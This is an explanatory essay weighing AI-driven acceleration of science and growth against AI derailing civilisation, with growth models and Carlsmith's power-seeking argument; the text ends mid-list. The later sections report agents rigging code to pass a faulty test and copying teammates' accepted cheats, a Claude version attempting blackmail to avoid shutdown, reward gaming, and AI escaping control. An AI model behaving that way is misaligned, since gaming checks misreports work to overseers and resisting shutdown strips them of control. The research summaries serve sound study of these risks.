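# Could AI derail civilisation or speed its progress? The arguments, the forecasts and the trade-off

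## What AI derailment means

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work of science and engineering, which could bring cures, inventions and economic growth far sooner than people could alone. AI could also do so much damage, by failing or by serving the wrong people, that civilisation never recovers. The two prospects are hard to separate, because the abilities that would let AI speed up research are largely the ones that would make its failure dangerous.

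*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism can also identify a therapy, so broadly suppressing such abilities would hold back medicine along with weapons. Similarly, a program that finds flaws in other programs helps both engineers who fix those flaws and attackers who exploit them, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes.

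Misuse is only part of the problem. An AI system that answers a question and stops leaves time for someone to check the answer. A useful AI researcher has to choose the next step, carry it out, look at the result and continue, perhaps for weeks, with access to tools and computers. This requires much the same properties (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine as those that could let an AI system act on the world with little human direction. But they also observe that a system can excel at mathematics and still have little influence outside the setting in which people use it.

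The conflict is sharpest when AI does research on AI. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers an "intelligence explosion" in which they take over the rest of the work and years of advances take months or less. The benefits would come sooner, but people would have less time to notice that something was going wrong. Safety research might not keep pace because, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to speed up.

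### Derailment, catastrophe and interruption

AI derailment means that the development of advanced AI goes wrong in a way that permanently lowers civilisation's long-run prospects. Most AI failures will not meet this definition because their damage will be temporary. If a trading algorithm crashes a stock market, for example, people find the fault, absorb the losses and carry on.

A global catastrophe is far worse. Forecasters often define it as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Even a loss on that scale can leave civilisation's long-term prospects intact. The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of humanity in the fourteenth century, and European civilisation survived the loss of a quarter to a half of its population. A derailment need not kill anyone. People might stay healthy and rich but permanently lose any say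 in where civilisation goes. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating claims about severe disruption from claims about permanent loss. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not yet evidence that the survivors could never rebuild, and a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery will never come.

An interruption is an event, such as a war, a depression or new regulation, that delays or halts AI development. Some authors, including Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), call these events derailments, nearly the reverse of the meaning above. A stall is a marked slowing of AI progress or of AI's effect on technology at large. It can happen without an outside shock, for example if researchers run out of methods that work. Stagnation is a long period in which civilisation makes little or no technological progress in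 any field.

### The end states

AI derails civilisation if its development leads to human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, lock-in, or permanent stagnation. Derailment overlaps heavily with what philosophers call existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. But an existential catastrophe could have a cause other than AI, such as an asteroid, and a derailment could be less severe, for instance if AI permanently reduced what civilisation could achieve by a fifth.

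Extinction in the strict sense means that no human being remains alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. People live far apart, and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the last survivors die as well as the first victims. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds two qualifications in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. She also argues that, from an impartial point of view, extinction need not be a catastrophe if other beings with comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced humans.

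In an unrecovered collapse, people survive but lose advanced industry and the institutions that ran it, and never regain the capacity for either. A recovery would still count if it took centuries or didn't restore today's states and companies.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes every existential catastrophe as a locked-in future, and reserves "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form, with no way out. Social scientists use "lock-in" more loosely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a technological lock-in that comes from sunk costs, routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch at once. Societies do escape this kind of lock-in if they are willing to accept the losses.

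Permanent stagnation could look quite peaceful. People would live on with roughly the same knowledge and wealth, but they would miss the discoveries that further progress would have brought. AI could cause this if, say, a government used it to suppress any research that might threaten its power. Several of these outcomes could happen without a sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people losing control of the state as AI takes over its work, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes smaller shocks that accumulate and end in collapse.

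### Three test cases

Suppose an AI system carries out a cyberattack that destroys a year's worth of world output. No recession has come close to that, and hunger and failing hospitals might kill enough people to make the attack a global catastrophe. But if most factories, knowledge and institutions survive, growth resumes, and civilisation reaches each later stage a year or a few years late. Over a future of many centuries, that delays civilisation without derailing it. The attack would be a derailment if it also destroyed what the survivors needed to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that, for this reason, two disasters with the same immediate losses can lead to very different futures.

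A stable dictatorship that relies on AI is harder to judge, because whether it counts as a derailment depends partly on how long it lasts. It would be a derailment if it lasted for good and kept most people miserable, but it may not be if it fell after two hundred years, and nobody living in its first decade could be sure which would happen. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, when soldiers changed sides or when a rival state won a war. AI might stop any of these from ending a regime. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and a country much stronger than the rest of the world combined would have no rival to fear. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that explosive technological progress would produce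 many such ways to stay in power in quick succession.

Greaves illustrates the difficulty with an imagined case. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Only the dictator's inner circle knows that AI has made the regime permanent. Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover, even if people discover the truth later. The discovery rightly makes everyone more pessimistic, but it does not cause the loss. Greaves therefore favours judging an event by how far it would reduce the expected value of the future, counting what the event would cause but not what it would merely reveal. On that approach, one can call a takeover catastrophic without first proving that it will last forever.

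The last case is a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI. This is an interruption, however long it lasts, because AI has not gone wrong, but it could still be an enormous loss. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that a pause presented as brief could become a "permaban", so that nobody ever gains the benefits of superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential people could realise without such AI, which is mostly guesswork. Other technology would presumably keep improving, so a ban alone would not mean stagnation. Even supporters of a ban may not want it to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty of unlimited duration in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity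 to build superintelligence eventually. A ban would be part of a derailment only if an AI disaster frightened governments into it, because AI would then have caused the permanent loss.

### Acceleration and the levels of AI

Acceleration is a lasting rise, caused by AI, in the rate of scientific, technological or economic progress. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, the economy would double in a little over seven years instead of about 35. A one-time gain in output does not count as acceleration. If AI raised output by 10% once and growth then returned to 2%, the economy would stay about five years ahead of its old path.

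How much acceleration a writer expects depends partly on the kind of AI they have in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though authors set the bar differently. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Transformative AI can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean under $25 an hour, and they also require the systems to be in use on a large scale. By their standard, a machine that could do any job for $1,000 an hour would not qualify, and neither would driverless vehicles that replaced every human driver. Superintelligence is more capable than either AGI or transformative AI, and some authors reserve the word for AI that surpasses the combined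 intelligence of humanity. Two forecasters who expect the same technical progress may therefore give different dates for "AGI" because they define it differently.

### Hazard rates, conditional probability and expected value

A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If severe depressions strike once every 200 years on average, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose in one of their estimates, the hazard rate is about 0.5% a year. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. If the rate stays the same, the chance over a century is about 39%.

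A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs, and a conditional forecast is a prediction in this form. Sienicki and Sienicki use the idea to split existential risk from AI into two branches, one that passes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one that does not. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, and that if it happens there is a 20% chance that humanity never recovers. Suppose also that without any catastrophe there is a 1% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control. Then the total is

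(0.10 × 0.20) + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.020 + 0.009 = 0.029,

or 2.9%. Someone who quoted only the 20% would make the danger sound seven times as large, and someone who forgot the quiet branch would miss nearly a third of it.

Expected value is an average in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. It gives a way to put numbers on the dictatorship. Let humanity's future be worth 100 units without a takeover and nothing if humanity dies out at once. Suppose a takeover has a 90% chance of being permanent, which would leave a future worth 10, and a 10% chance of ending soon enough to restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is

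(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 100) = 19,

so the takeover costs 81 of the 100 units. Greaves calls an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction" of the future's expected value, and suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable reading of "large". The takeover passes at 50% and fails at 90%. Greaves accepts this vagueness, since the concept itself has no sharp edge.

### Four positions

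McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of voices in this dispute, and four positions matter most here. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI could greatly accelerate progress. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would almost certainly end in lasting catastrophe, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also takes the danger of extinction very seriously. Others expect AI to stall or to change things slowly. They can cite Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, though the pair still expect stunning advances that fall short of that high bar. Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, going without superintelligence is the greater danger, because age and disease will otherwise kill them all. A person can hold more than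 one of these positions. For example, the survey by Amadori and colleagues lists Amodei among those who see a real risk of extinction.

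## The case that AI will accelerate progress

People who expect AI to accelerate progress start from a standard idea in economics. In the long run, living standards rise mainly because people find better ways of doing things, and everyone can use a good idea at once. Any number of factories can use the same vaccine recipe, for example, whereas each dose protects only one patient. Average income can therefore rise with the total stock of ideas, which grows faster when more people are looking for new ones.

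Skilled researchers are scarce because each takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and birth rates are falling in most countries. AI could lift this limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) points out that anyone can copy software perfectly at no cost and run the copies on all available hardware, but nobody can copy a skilled brain. If one AI system could do the work of a good scientist, the number of copies doing that work would soon be limited only by the number of chips available to run them.

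The writer Holden Karnofsky calls a system of this kind PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It would do essentially everything that people now do to advance science and technology, so human researchers would not hold it up. Karnofsky thinks PASTA is more likely than not to arrive this century. Amodei pictures "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicted that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He doesn't predict a thousandfold speed-up, because cells and patients take time to respond and some questions need data that nobody has collected.

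### The production function for ideas

Economists express the argument as a production function, an equation that gives output in terms of inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this one:

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the amount by which it rises per year, and R is research effort. The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress; if it is lower, some of the extra teams make the same discoveries. The last symbol, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

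g = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If research effort stays the same, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls as A rises. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses values equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 3. With those values, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. If technology doubled while research effort stayed the same, technology's growth rate would fall to an eighth of what it was.

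Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Suppose that each 1% rise in technology raises the amount of research a chip can do by η%. Research effort then rises along with technology, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λη − β). Whether it rises or falls depends on a single ratio:

r = λη ÷ β

The parameter r is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, progress continues but gradually slows.

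Suppose efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time, and λ is 1. With r = 2, the next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and an infinite series of doublings would take only 41 months in total. With r = 0.5, the next doublings take 24, 48 and 96 months. Some physical limit would stop the process before efficiency became infinite, but ten doublings would already mean a thousandfold improvement.

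### AI that improves AI

AI research on AI creates the most direct feedback loop. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even fully automated research can fail to produce an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. But progress can also start to speed itself up while people still do part of the work.

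Their test for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no additional people or chips, is a product of three responses:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each response is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Their product therefore measures the effect of one trip around the loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI leads to more research, and more research improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score compiled by the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, so the loop has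 about 60% of the strength required to sustain itself. They think the figure has been rising, but it is based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, which may be wrong.

Tadepalli objects to another simplification: the basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, as is the idea that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same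 chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

The efficiency condition is the one above, λη ÷ β > 1. The capability condition is

λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here μ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when technology rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The shortage matters less as σ approaches 1.

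Tadepalli estimates efficiency gains by combining four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year by this measure, while research staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates (0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms) is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

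For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and arrives at a capability ratio of 3.45. But the 60% estimate assumes that task lengths in AI research have the same spread as those in METR's set of 96 tasks, even though some research projects are much longer than any task in the set.

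Both ratios are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The speed of efficiency gains matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The earlier estimates of the return to software research that Tadepalli collects also fall on both sides of 1: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

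Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is too weak, and Tadepalli finds it about strong enough, but the results are compatible. The 9% figure describes research in which people still do much of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks what would happen in the long run if recent trends continued and the human share kept shrinking.

Both calculations could still omit something important. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that laboratories need for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Progress could also come in spurts, because AI will improve some parts of the process more than others. For example, if a piece of code already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed,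 AI can make it at most twice as fast.

### Chips, factories and the wider economy

Faster AI research would not necessarily bring faster medical progress or cheaper houses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow ones. AI might therefore become very good at optimising software, where answers are easy to check, while remaining mediocre at work for which good data are scarce.

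Other loops run through the physical economy. AI can help design better chips, and income from AI can pay for more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, and the loops with better odds are slower, since a chip factory takes years to build.

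The loops can reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors sends output towards infinity within six years.

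Growth could also rise a great deal without an explosion of new ideas. Until now, more machines have needed more people to run them. If an office buys ten computers for each clerk, nine sit idle. Growiec and Prettner argue that this changes once AI and robots can do every essential task. Machines can then replace people, and an economy can grow by using machines to make more machines. Its growth rate would rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20–30% a year based on Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser chips. At those rates, an economy doubles in roughly two and a half to four years. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically on its own, whereas automating research alone might not.

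This route does not depend on r being above 1, but AI would have to do physical work as well as research. Growiec and Prettner also assume that energy and other inputs keep up, and that Moore's law continues at its historical pace. The last assumption is a big one. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries such as semiconductors has required more and more research effort, so the 20–30% figure may depend on AI taking over that research.

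### Weak links

The main objection is that the slowest remaining tasks limit the pace of progress. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) discusses an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986 the failure of one rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and improving the rest of the shuttle would not have saved it.

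Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, coding and analysis and 10 on a laboratory experiment. If AI makes the first 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of just over fivefold. If AI makes that work instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days. The speed-up is then tenfold, which is the most any AI can achieve as long as every project needs the same 10 days for the experiment.

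Jones and Tonetti apply the same logic to the whole economy. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. If AI did all the work that people can do remotely at a computer, worth about a third of GDP, the gain would be 18% with σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which is rather pessimistic. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be about 78%. Even that huge gain would happen only once and would not permanently speed up growth.

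Jones and Tonetti then let AI take over more tasks each year, in research as well as production. In one simulation, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

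The slow simulation is closer to the fast one than it looks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth becomes explosive when a measure of feedback exceeds 1, and that measure is 0.95 in the slow simulation. Growth there would eventually reach 19% a year, though only after a very long time. The historical estimates behind these numbers are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have. If automation actually spread at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that estimate drops to 0.1 percentage points.

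### Can AI remove the weak links?

Those who expect rapid acceleration accept that slow tasks hold back fast ones, but they doubt that the slow tasks will stay slow. In the 100-day project, automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold speed-up, 99% allows a hundredfold one, and 99.9% a thousandfold one. Because the last few percentage points add most of the speed-up, AI that keeps learning new tasks will seem to have a modest effect for a long time and then a very large one. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth likewise explodes once AI has automated the last weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough, and Tadepalli's capability ratio of 3.45 suggests that automation is spreading fast enough within AI research.

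Researchers can also work around a bottleneck. If experiments are slow and analysis takes almost no time, a laboratory will run many simulations and only the most informative experiments. The tenfold limit assumes that no such substitution is possible (σ = 0). With σ = 0.61, the main value in Tadepalli's model, automating 90% of tasks allows a speed-up of at most about 370-fold, and only with unlimited computing power.

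How well this reply works depends on the field. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models the effect of AI on research in areas from cancer treatment to software design. The speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. AI research has an advantage because most of it happens on computers. Better AI can shorten a clinical trial that needs five years of follow-up only by finding an earlier sign of whether the treatment works. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is about what one would expect if a tenth of biomedical research remained as slow as it is now.

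### Growth forecasts from near zero to 30% a year

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu, writing in 2024, expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would make the economy 1% and 7% larger. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, enough to make an economy nearly 14 times as large in a decade.

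| Forecast | What AI does | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Automates some tasks over a decade | Adds less than 0.1 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same, with different data | Adds 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Continues the automation seen since 1950 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Makes all machines improve as computers have | Growth of 9.6% a year in 2040 |
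| Growiec and Prettner | Does every essential task | Growth rises towards 20–30% a year, no date given |
| Bayesian Investor | Automates work sooner than Jones assumes | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

The low and high estimates differ partly because they are for different technologies. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that the low estimates consider only models about as capable as GPT-4 and assume that businesses adopt them slowly. The high estimates assume AGI that improves itself. Even a sound estimate of what GPT-4 could do for the economy may therefore be of little use for predicting AI's effects in 2040.

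That does not explain the dispute with Jones and Tonetti, who do consider AI that can eventually do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces that disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's forecast differs mainly because it puts automation earlier. In 2021 Tom Davidson, who later worked on the model of linked sectors, took an intermediate view. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he saw a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100.

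Weak links could also make the dangers of AI arrive before most of its benefits. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain fails if any one of its links breaks. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for economic growth, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

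## The case that AI could permanently damage civilisation

A criminal who used AI to break into a virology laboratory would be a familiar threat with a better tool. The best-known argument that AI could derail civilisation does not need a criminal. People build AI systems because they are useful, some of the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people find that they cannot take back control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into premises, which come to roughly this:

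1. People will be able to build very capable AI systems that make plans and act on them, and will have strong reasons to do so.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Those goals will give the systems reason to seek power over people.
4. People will fail to stop them.
5. The loss of control will be permanent and will cost humanity most of its potential.

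The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. But most objections only make a premise less likely, and even a modest chance of losing everything matters. Carlsmith himself put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and at over 10% a year later.

### Very capable AI

The systems Carlsmith worries about would outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They would make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what more power would let them do. Companies have reason to build such systems, which would make excellent researchers and managers because of these same properties.

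Some critics doubt that "superintelligence" makes sense, because intelligence is a bundle of abilities, including memory, reasoning, language and invention, and there may be no single scale on which a machine could surpass us. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) find this objection weak, because a mind that had exactly a person's thoughts, but a trillion times faster, would clearly be superintelligent. They also think that AI of roughly human ability could be dangerous enough. A better objection is that progress could stop before AI becomes that capable.

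### Unintended goals

Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they train AI on stand-ins, which can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry ones. An agent can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

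Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes both cases and is not much alarmed by them, because the systems were very simple. Some misalignment is almost certain in any AI, but most of it would be harmless, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument depends on goals so badly skewed that a system would permanently disempower humanity to achieve them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that gave every living person tumours because this was the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

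The usual reply is that a system can know what people want without caring about it. Carlsmith expects a sophisticated system to understand what its trainers are looking for, whatever its own goals are. So a well-meaning system would probably give the answer GPT-4o gave, but so would one that had only learned which answers people like.

Recent models have broken rules that they could clearly read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty. Agents could deal with this honestly by handing in a working solution and accepting one failed test, or by pointing out that the test was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

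Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work and told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The statement about acceptance seems to have caused the increase, because only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when Vaid removed it. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

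This is good evidence that AI systems can understand an instruction and disobey it, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting goals. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But the rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

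### From goals to power

An AI with some odd goal might seek power because a few things, such as staying in operation, having resources and keeping options open, help with almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

Thorstad agrees that power is useful but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek power and keep seeking it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines the main informal argument and a leading mathematical one, and finds that neither shows this.

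In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers an earlier version of this criticism with a model in which the agent's final goals are unknown, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose there are two doors, one leaving 99 possible outcomes open and the other leading only to a different one. An agent with random goals will choose the first door 99% of the time. If each door instead leads to 50 outcomes, the agent is equally likely to choose either, and considering power doesn't help predict which. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is a real tendency but often a poor guide to behaviour. It is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would leave almost every outcome open.

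The danger is greatest for the most capable systems. But developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, and an AI that cared enough about people would turn down absolute power, much as Thorstad turns down the bank robbery. Whether AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale therefore depends largely on how skewed its goals can become in training, a question Tarsney leaves open.

In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems would have more reason to resist if people constantly replaced them and frustrated their goals. They mention a test in which a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down.

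### Failing to stop it

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that would work against the people trying to contain them, unlike contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. If a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can simply shut the system down. An AI that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove.

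Optimists expect weak systems to misbehave before strong ones do, and clumsily enough that people notice the problem while it is still small. Carlsmith thinks these early failures will help but doubts they will be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or they may fix only the symptom. For example, if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what they can get away with, so failures could become rarer as they become more serious.

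Vaid's experiments show that catching bad behaviour can fail to stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Warnings worked better. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. These agents were not trying to hide anything or defeat the reviewer, so correcting a system that was may be harder than these results suggest.

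Companies do not always react quickly either. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

People might also keep using a system they distrust. Carlsmith compares this to breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and design vaccines and win elections for anyone who feeds them well. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might seize power, somebody facing a pandemic or a stronger rival would be tempted to use them. Competition does not always lead people to take such risks. Drug companies compete fiercely, but regulation, legal liability and the market keep most dangerous drugs off the shelves. Carlsmith accepts the comparison and treats how strong such safeguards will be for AI as an open empirical question.

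### Would the loss be permanent?

An AI's reasons for taking power would usually also be reasons to keep it. It would not grow old, it could store copies of itself, and it could stop people from building a rival. Human rulers have never had all these advantages.

Being ruled by AI might not be a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not count AI political control as one if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Other philosophers, whom Thorstad cites, suggest that our successors might be wiser than we are. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people should always stay in charge, but he objects to systems that take power without consent. A benevolent takeover might even raise civilisation's prospects, and so not be a derailment, but people who had lost control could not correct matters if it turned out badly or their treatment later got worse.

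### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues turn the argument around and ask how humanity could come through the next few thousand years. They describe four "survival stories", and at least one has to come true:

- In a **technical plateau**, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
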